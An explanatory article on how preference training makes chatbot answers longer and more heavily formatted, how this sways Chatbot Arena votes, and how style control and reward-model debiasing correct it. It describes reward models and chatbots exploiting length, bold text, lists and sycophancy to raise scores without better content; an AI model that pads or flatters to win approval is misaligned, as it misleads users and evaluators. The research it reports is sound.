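# How style learned in preference training won votes on chatbot leaderboards

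## How crowd leaderboards and preference training work

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by visitors' votes. Developers train these models partly on human judgments of which answers are better, and this training made their answers longer, more heavily formatted and friendlier. Manning's *Style and information*, a textbook chapter, calls the long replies, emoji, bulleted lists and heavy markdown (simple markup that displays as headings and bold text) "chattiness". Visitors to the site tended to vote for such answers. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published a second ranking that controlled for answer length and markdown formatting, and the order of the models changed. A dispute followed in April 2025 over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement that the programmer Willison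 (2025) quoted, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the site was customized for human preference.

The site began as a project of LMSYS, which grew out of a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes from the week after April 24, 2023. In September 2024 the project left LMSYS for its own website, lmarena.ai, as LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported, and took the name LMArena. The founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., on April 17, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). In early 2026 the company shortened its name from LMArena to Arena. By then it claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. The founders promised that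 the leaderboard would never favour any developer. The company makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so its customers can include the developers it ranks.

### A battle, from prompt to vote

A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt of their choice, such as a request for a poem, a bug fix or medical advice. Two models answer it, and the answers appear side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before pressing one of four buttons to vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the options as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast once the names are visible do not count toward the ranking, and the operators also filter out conversations that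 contain the name of a model or its developer.

LMArena chooses the two models in each battle. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), at least one must be publicly available, and public models appear more often if their scores are high or still uncertain. The other may be an unreleased model under a codename. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the public leaderboard.

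Voters get no marking scheme and no reference answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who ran the leaderboard, explained in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked only which answer was better because it would be hard to make so many voters apply the same grading standard. Later evidence supports that choice, since absolute marks would have drifted over the months studied, while comparisons held fairly steady. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and they concluded that voters had become harder to satisfy. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

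By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, which makes them a poor sample of everyone who uses a chatbot at work. To check the quality of the votes, they took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and one of two weaker models, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers blind, using a search engine to check facts. The students spent three to five minutes on each judgment. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The voters also chose GPT-4-Turbo somewhat less often than the students did. Against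 Llama-2-13B, the weaker of its two opponents, it won 81% of the voters' judgments and 87% to 89% of the students'. The sample is small and the models are old, but the direction of the difference matters for the question of style, because voters can see an answer's layout at a glance, while factual errors often take longer to spot.

Developers care about the result for commercial as well as technical reasons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, called it the de facto standard for comparing generative models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of spending by these scores. The ranking can also affect which model the public gets. Singh and colleagues describe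 a developer near the end of a project with several candidate versions, each a little better at something, and point out that a clear lead on such a leaderboard can settle the choice. Arena says that its users' votes have already changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release.

### From votes to points

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, corrects for this by giving every competitor a single number, its strength, and assuming that the difference between two strengths fixes the odds between them. If s_A and s_B are the strengths of models A and B, then

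P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If the two models are equally strong, A's probability of winning is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's advantage in strength grows. Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In practice this is a logistic regression with one row for each battle, in which one model has the value 1, its opponent −1 and every other model 0. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Two models can be compared even if they never faced each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

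The site used Elo ratings until it switched to this method in December 2023. Elo, which comes from chess, adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so recent games count for more. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on the rating system from that month, gave two reasons for the switch. A fixed version of a language model does not improve or decline as a chess player does, and the operators already had the full history of votes. Fitting all the votes at once gave steadier ratings and better estimates of their uncertainty.

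The published numbers still look like chess ratings because the operators convert the strengths to a similar scale. The site's code, which bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduced, used a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1000. In terms of the strengths above, a model's rating R is 1000 + 400 × s / ln 10, or roughly 1000 + 174s. Put in points, the formula for a battle becomes

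P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so A should get about 64% of the votes, with ties split evenly. In the December 2023 table, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 1217 and an earlier version of GPT-4 had 1153, a 64-point lead that predicts a 59% share. A 10-point lead predicts only 51.4%. The starting value of 1000 doesn't affect these shares, because adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change the differences.

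Small leads are also subject to statistical error. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, ranked models on one public set of battles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points (95% interval 1118 to 1131), an earlier preview of the same model came second with 1098 (1082 to 1114), and xAI's Grok 4 came third with 1093 (1078 to 1108). The intervals for second and third place largely overlapped, so the data could not separate those two models. The site therefore publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position.

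The formula doesn't record why a visitor preferred one answer. Whether an answer wins for a correct proof or a pleasant layout, the win raises the model's strength. If a habit of presentation raised a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53.6%, the model would gain 25 points, which can mean several places near the top of a crowded table. The operators can correct for this by adding columns to the same regression for measurable features of the answers, which is how they control for style.

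### Training on preferences

Most developers use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a model that can continue text into a chatbot that people like to use. RLHF begins with comparisons much like those on the leaderboard. The developer has the chatbot write two or more answers to each of a large set of prompts, then asks annotators to mark the best one. The annotators are usually paid and follow written instructions.

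Human labels are too slow and expensive for the next stage, in which the chatbot may write millions of answers, so the developer trains a second model to predict them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each labelled pair tends to get the higher number, and the usual formula is Bradley-Terry again, with individual answers in place of whole chatbots. If r_1 and r_2 are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is

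P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_2 − r_1))

If a reward model scores one answer one point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Like a leaderboard vote, an annotator's label doesn't include the reason for the choice. If annotators chose the longer of two answers more often than not, a reward model can predict many of their choices by giving longer answers higher scores.

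The developer then trains the chatbot itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's answers become less probable under the model it started from. In symbols, training tries to raise the average of

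r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer, π_0(y|x) the probability under the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable the further the policy moves away from them. With a small β the policy can chase the score a long way.

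PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common algorithm for this last stage. It shifts the policy toward answers that scored better than expected and limits the size of each update so that one batch of scores can't change the policy too much. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, say 16, and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

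### Surrogates and transfer

A reward model is a learned surrogate for human judges. Another common surrogate is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to pick the better of two answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey of the field, describes LLM judges as a scalable way to approximate preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. Arena's *Research* page says that developers optimize most language models against one of these surrogates, and raises the question of how to know whether it can be trusted. In the check on GPT-4-Turbo's battles, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the voters 76% of the time, about as often as the graduate students did.

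A change made in training that raises a surrogate's score transfers if people also like the new answers better. For example, if a chatbot learns to write longer answers because its reward model scores them higher, the change transfers if voters also come to prefer its answers, but not if they are indifferent or annoyed. An exploit is a change that raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Whether an exploit can transfer depends on what that is. If a reward model's score is only meant to predict approval, a change that wins more approval from people is not an exploit. If the score is meant to track accuracy or usefulness, a confident tone that adds nothing to the content could be an exploit that both raises the score and wins votes.

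Annotators, a reward model and voters therefore all judge answers between the first label and the final rank, but under different conditions. Annotators follow a developer's instructions and each judge a great many answers. Chiang and colleagues list a set of training comparisons from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with about 339,000 conversations from 143 people, or nearly 2,400 each, whereas the Arena data of January 2024 had fewer than three per user. Answers averaged 79 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's set and 269 on Arena. The reward model scores new answers by extending the pattern of the annotators' choices, without instructions or fact-checking. Voters ask their own questions, are unpaid and can leave whenever they like. The separation between voters and annotators is also incomplete, because the site shares conversations with the developers of the unreleased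 models it tests and, according to Arena's *How It Works*, passes some visitor feedback to developers to help them build better models.

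## How reward-model training produces long, heavily formatted answers

Researchers noticed in early RLHF experiments that answers grew longer, and mostly dismissed this as a by-product of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone. Its 7-billion-parameter models are long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but the experiments are still useful because they trace a preference for length from the labels to the finished chatbot.

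### Length

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three sets of preference data, then used PPO to train a chatbot against each reward model. WebGPT had about 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack had 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, with upvotes in place of labels. RLCD had 40,000 pairs from synthetic conversations. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the label depended on whether its instructions had asked for a helpful or an unhelpful answer. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

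Training also raised the average reward. To measure how much of that rise came from length, *A Long Way to Go* sorted the answers written before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward inside each bin. If training only made answers longer, each bin's average would stay the same, and the overall average would rise because more answers fell into the higher-scoring bins. Gains inside the bins therefore measure improvement among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, these gains accounted for 0.02 of the 0.82 rise in average reward, or about 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

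The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the answers had grown so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after training. In a second run, the researchers tripled the penalty for departing from the starting model. Answers then averaged 120 tokens, and the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so lengthening them could contribute less to the gain.

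Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and gave PPO a formula that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, whatever it contains. For each dataset, a panel of 12 LLM judges compared the trained chatbots' answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. Chatbots trained only on this length score won 56% of the comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Chatbots trained in the usual way, with reward models, won 58%, 58% and 63%.

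Singhal and colleagues warned that these judges might favour length themselves. But length alone doesn't explain the wins. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the length-only chatbots. The researchers suspect that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the chatbot reached its target by adding description. If so, some of the extra length was useful to readers, and the chatbot didn't win purely by exploiting a bias towards longer answers.

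The labels favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models' scores tracked length much more closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length.

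To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap grew large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when the label favoured the shorter one. Length is much easier for a reward model to learn than accuracy or clarity. The WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of test labels, about six percentage points more than always choosing the longer answer would.

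### Bold text, lists and emoji

Length was the first such feature that researchers studied closely, partly because it is easy to measure. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did the same for formatting. It first counted how often preferred and rejected answers contained each feature in four collections of comparisons. Voters judged the pairs in Arena. GPT-4 judged those in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's own, and in UltraFeedback, a training set. The fourth collection, RLHFlow, combines many open preference datasets. Each cell in the table gives the figure for preferred answers first, then the figure for rejected answers.

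| Collection | Average words | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Exclamation marks (%) | Emoji (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 192 / 160 | 7.6 / 4.5 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 18.5 / 15.8 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 325 / 239 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 1.99 / 1.40 |
| UltraFeedback | 198 / 175 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 22.5 / 24.0 | 1.08 / 1.00 |
| RLHFlow | 167 / 140 | 2.4 / 1.7 | 15.0 / 10.8 | 15.4 / 15.9 | 0.49 / 0.61 |

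In all four collections, preferred answers were longer and more often contained bold text and lists. These counts can't show that the answers were preferred for their formatting, because a stronger chatbot may both format more and answer better. The judging method may also matter. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each answer separate marks for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The formatting differences between preferred and rejected answers were smaller there than in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave one overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that layout has less influence on the result when the judge marks specific qualities.

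To isolate formatting, they built pairs of answers that differed only in one formatting feature. They collected answers to Arena prompts from seven small open models, picked out those that contained the feature, and made a second version of each without it, giving 200 pairs per feature. A scorer unaffected by bold text, for example, should choose the bold version about half the time, and with 200 pairs, chance alone would rarely move that share outside 43% to 57%. The next table shows how often five publicly available preference models, all built on Llama models, chose the version with the feature, with ties counted as half.

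| Preference model | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Emoji (%) | Exclamation marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 |
| Pairwise model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 |

All five gave a large advantage to bold text, and four gave one to lists. Their results for emoji and exclamation marks were mixed. GPT-4 Turbo, used as an LLM judge, chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emoji 86.75% of the time. Zephyr, an older chatbot used as a scorer, chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time.

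A small difference in the training data can be enough to bias a reward model. FsfairX's developers trained it on the RLHFlow collection, where emoji appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones. In the controlled pairs, it chose the version with emoji only 15% of the time. Exclamation marks were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, and FsfairX gave lower scores to answers with them too. Zhang and colleagues note that, for every feature, FsfairX's preference matched the direction of the difference in its training data.

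Formatting could also reverse a judgment about content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers that worked out the length of a building's shadow and ranked the more rigorous one higher. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer and changed nothing else, GPT-4 ranked that one higher instead. The researchers chose such examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

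The next experiment tested how much biased data it takes to teach a reward model such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed the examples with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. A reward model trained on the stripped data alone chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, just outside the range that chance would explain. That rose to 61% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, 66% at 0.35%, and 88% at 0.7%. Teaching a preference for lists took even less biased data. The model chose lists 51% of the time at baseline, 71.5% with 0.14% biased data, and 77.5% with 0.7%.

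The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 at most. This small number is less surprising because only the feature could explain the label in each added pair, so every pair trained the reward model toward the same preference. In an ordinary comparison, the two answers differ in dozens of ways, any of which could explain the label. The same share of bold text in real preference data would therefore probably have a weaker effect.

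### Why a slight bias grows

Selection can turn a weak preference in a reward model into a large change in what a chatbot writes. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that a reward model scores each answer as

reward = q + 0.3z

where q is the answer's quality and z is its length, measured in standard deviations from the chatbot's average. Assume that quality and length both follow a bell curve and have nothing to do with each other. The tilt toward length is modest. If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a 57% chance of winning.

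Now use this reward for best-of-16 sampling. The best of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Part of that advantage comes from quality and part from length. If s is the standard deviation of quality, the average length of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the mean, is

1.77 × 0.3 / √(s² + 0.3²)

If quality varies a lot (s = 1), the chosen answer is on average about 0.5 standard deviations longer than the chatbot's mean length. If quality varies little (s = 0.3), it is about 1.25 standard deviations longer. For a chatbot whose answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, that means about 230 tokens in the first case and 275 in the second. The reward model is the same in both cases, but in the second the 16 answers are nearly equal in quality, as they might be for an easy question, so length decides the choice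 more often.

This also reduces the gain in quality. With s = 0.3, the chosen answer is 0.37 points better than average, whereas selecting on quality alone would have made it 0.53 points better.

Training can repeat the selection many times. Suppose each round raises the chatbot's average answer length to that of the answers chosen in that round, and the spread of lengths stays the same. Four rounds at half a standard deviation each would then add 120 tokens. In practice, the penalty for departing from the starting model limits this growth, and the spread of lengths can shrink. But according to Zhang and colleagues, training exploits formatting so readily because a chatbot can always add another list or bold heading, while its knowledge and skill limit how much it can improve the content.

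They also ran a best-of-n test, which shows the effect of selection without any training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Meta, wrote up to 256 answers per prompt, and they used a reward model deliberately biased toward bold text and lists to pick one. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose, but by less, with the reward model trained on the stripped data.

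Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3-8B that had been trained only to imitate example answers and almost never used bold. They trained it against the reward model with both injected biases in three ways, each using about 60,000 prompts. In offline DPO, the model wrote all its answers at the start, the reward model ranked them, and training used those fixed pairs. In online DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three batches, and the updated model wrote new answers for each batch. In PPO, the reward model scored new answers throughout training.

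The share of answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 4.2% under offline DPO, 22.7% under PPO and 26.9% under online DPO. The share with lists rose from 27% to 44.8%, 46.9% and 55.6% respectively, so PPO increased bold text much more than offline DPO did but lists only slightly more. After its first batch of 20,000 prompts, online DPO had produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with all 60,000. Formatting increased further in the later batches, when the model was choosing among answers that already contained more of it.

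Scores on other tests moved much less. The starting model solved 76.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.5% after online DPO and 73.6% after PPO. Scores on a programming test changed by at most a point. By contrast, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1% under online DPO. The correction doesn't adjust for bold text or lists, and AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4, so formatting may account for part of the gain.

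Training can produce the same growth without injected data. Zhang and colleagues list a public chatbot that other researchers trained from the same starting model, using online DPO and a larger set of ordinary preference data. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the chatbots trained on deliberately biased rewards. Another public model, trained with PPO, used bold in only 7.9% of its answers but lists in 57.4%. Which formatting habit grows seems to depend on the reward model and the training method as well as the chatbot.

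Rewards that don't come from preference labels can also make answers longer. Some developers now score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include. Answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. Criteria about what to leave out showed no such link, but they carried little weight.

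### Remedies in training

The most direct remedy is to subtract points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the LLM judges preferred these answers to the ordinary PPO chatbot's only 44% of the time. The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, rescaling rewards, and removing overlong answers from training. These measures often reduced the growth in length but never stopped it, and all of them lowered the final reward.

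Changing the data gave mixed results. The researchers removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won about as often as it lost. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model then matched only 52.6% of the test labels, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62. The method succeeded on Stack, where the chatbot trained on the balanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO version. Singhal and colleagues think the Stack pairs may have contained other easily learned features.

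Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept the data as it was and changed the reward model. Theirs gives each answer two scores, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two has to predict the annotators' choices, and training also tries to make the following term as small as possible:

|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length

The term is lowest when r_L correlates perfectly with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with length. A second term pushes the two scores to use different internal features of the model. After training the reward model, the developer discards r_L and trains the chatbot on r_Q alone.

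The test used OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations with human rankings, in which annotators had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with length and matched 70.1% of the annotators' choices. With ODIN, the correlation fell to −0.03 and the accuracy only to 69.2%. Some bias remained, since both models still scored the longer answer higher in most of the pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter one. In those pairs, the ordinary model matched the annotators' choices 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%.

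Chen, Zhu and colleagues also had eight college students compare answers from chatbots trained with ODIN to answers from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The researchers matched the average lengths so that ODIN could not win just by being briefer. The students preferred ODIN's answers at every length tested, most clearly at 260 tokens. The study was small, with 60 prompts for each comparison, and the students, unlike leaderboard voters, were told to consider directness and brevity.

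Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-score design to formatting. Every answer has a length, but fewer than 2% of the answers in their data had bold text, so many training batches contained almost none and the correlation became unstable. With a mild setting, the reward model chose the bold version 56% of the time, down from 89%, but its accuracy on the chat section of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. They solved the problem by grouping the pairs with bold text together and skipping the correction for batches without any.

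With this change, the researchers could correct for bold and lists at once. The reward model chose the bold version 50.5% of the time, down from 89%, and the list version 53%, down from 92.5%. Accuracy was 97.2% on the chat section and rose from 85.1% to 89.7% on reasoning. Deleting all pairs that contained bold text or lists removed the bias just as well, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered chat accuracy to 92.2%. The researchers then used a corrected reward model to rank eight well-known chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, while most of the Llama models fell.

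Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature can leave its bias toward another unchanged or make it worse. OffsetBias, one of the five models in the table of win rates, is a version of FsfairX retrained on data designed to remove several known biases. The preference for bold dropped from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this as a general risk. Reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together in the training data, and when a developer suppresses one, training can favor the others more strongly. When length is suppressed, the most likely substitutes are a confident tone and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

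Some prompts call for long answers. According to the same paper, Bu and colleagues (2025) found that both balanced data and two-score reward models lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models scored short wrong answers above correct ones after their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers.

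Recent methods therefore correct for several features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, and adjusts the reward model during scoring instead of retraining it. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from Arena battles in which the voter chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will wrongly favor the longer answer.

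Developers also have to decide how much of this style to remove. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that style is part of what makes an answer useful, and that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. He compares how two versions of Tülu 3, an open model family he helped develop, answered a question about what RLHF is. The version trained only on example answers wrote four plain paragraphs. The version trained further with a form of DPO that controls for length wrote nearly twice as much, with numbered lists and 15 bold labels. Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar.

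He also describes a trade-off between chat style and other abilities. An early note from Alibaba on its Qwen models reported that DPO improved results in human preference tests but lowered benchmark scores. Starling Beta, a small chatbot from March 2024, is his example of a better balance. Its developers further trained an existing chatbot with a reward model and PPO, which moved it up ten places on Chatbot Arena. Its answers became longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped readers. Near the end of training, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, had to choose among several versions. They released one with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of those that LLM judges rated highest for chat.

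## How style control separates length and markdown from the model in live votes

In August 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Opus was sixteenth. Many users' experience suggested that the Claude models should have ranked higher. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* opened with this puzzle and attributed it partly to some models gaining votes by writing longer answers with more markdown.

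LMSYS kept all the votes and estimated how much length and markdown had contributed to the results, a method it named style control. Keeping only the battles in which both answers had about the same length and layout would have thrown away most of the votes.

### Adding style to the regression

The ordinary Bradley-Terry regression predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models alone. LMSYS added four style features: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of markdown list items, headers and bold passages. The predicted chance that model A beats model B is then

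P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = (s_A − s_B) + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4

As before, s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The numbers z_1 to z_4 measure how much A's answer exceeds B's in length, lists, headers and bold text in this battle, and they are negative when B's answer has more. The style coefficients γ_1 to γ_4 measure how much each feature affects votes. Each model has its own strength, but the four style coefficients are the same for all models and prompts. If the two answers match on all four features, the style terms are zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

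LMSYS writes the fitting problem more compactly. Training chooses β and γ to make the average of the following quantity over all battles as small as possible:

loss(sigmoid(X_i·β + Z_i·γ), Y_i)

Here i is the number of the battle and β is the list of all the models' strengths. X_i is the battle's row of model values, as in the ordinary regression, with the left-hand model as 1. Z_i is the list of the battle's style features and γ is the list of their coefficients. Y_i is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The loss, known as binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual result, so it is large when a confident prediction is wrong. LMSYS also weights the battles to correct for some models appearing more often than others.

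The regression can distinguish a strong model from a long-winded one because no model always writes at the same length. A model that usually writes more than its opponent might write three times as much in some battles, about the same amount in others, and occasionally less. The regression attributes the model's advantage to length if the model wins mainly when its answer is much longer, and to the model itself if it wins just as often when the lengths match.

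### How the features measure a difference

Counting the difference in tokens would treat very different cases alike. A reader will hardly notice that one answer has 500 tokens and the other 520, but an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the sum:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

For 520 tokens against 500, this gives 20/1020, or about 0.02. For 40 against 20, it gives 20/60, or about 0.33, so the same 20-token difference counts 17 times as much. An answer twice as long as its rival always scores 0.33, and one three times as long always scores 0.5. The value stays between −1 and 1.

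The same formula works less well for markdown, where many answers have a count of zero. One header against none gives 1, the highest possible value, and so do ten headers against none. Three headers against two give only 0.2. The headers feature therefore mostly records whether only one of the two answers used headers.

LMSYS then normalizes each feature so that the four coefficients are comparable. The post doesn't define this step, but the usual method is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). A feature then equals 1 when A's answer exceeds B's by one standard deviation more than average.

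Adding such terms to a regression is standard in statistics, and LMSYS cites a recent forerunner in the evaluation of language models, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by Dubois and colleagues. GPT-4, AlpacaEval's judge, also tended to favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues added a length term to a regression on the judge's choices, then used the regression to predict how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This is the correction behind the AlpacaEval win rates in Zhang and colleagues' training experiments. Its length term is

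tanh((length_A − length_B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so beyond a certain point extra length hardly counts. Unlike LMSYS's feature, this one treats 40 tokens against 20 exactly like 520 against 500.

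### How much length and markdown counted

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with length alone and with markdown alone. These are the style coefficients:

| Feature | All four features | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Each coefficient in this regression is a change in the logarithm of the odds of winning. If the normalized unit is one standard deviation, being that much longer than the rival answer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28. Between two equally strong models, this raises the win rate from 50% to 56%. One unit of strength is about 174 leaderboard points, so the advantage comes to 43 points. An extra standard deviation of lists adds about 5 points, headers about 4, and bold text about 3.

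How much longer an answer must be to gain the 43 points depends on the standard deviation of relative lengths, which the post doesn't give. If it were 0.3, for example, the answer would need to be nearly twice as long as its rival.

These numbers imply only a mild preference for longer answers in any single vote. If relative lengths follow a bell curve, the longer of two answers from equally strong models should win about 55% of the time. In the WebGPT training data that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won a similar share of labels, 55.7%, although that figure includes any difference in quality between the answers. A mild preference can still affect a leaderboard because it favors the longer answer in every battle. Suppose that model A leads model B by 60 points in the ordinary ranking, enough for 58.5% of the votes, and that A's answers are on average one standard deviation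 longer. Subtracting 43 points for length leaves a lead of about 17 points, so A should win only about 52.4% of battles in which their answers are equally long.

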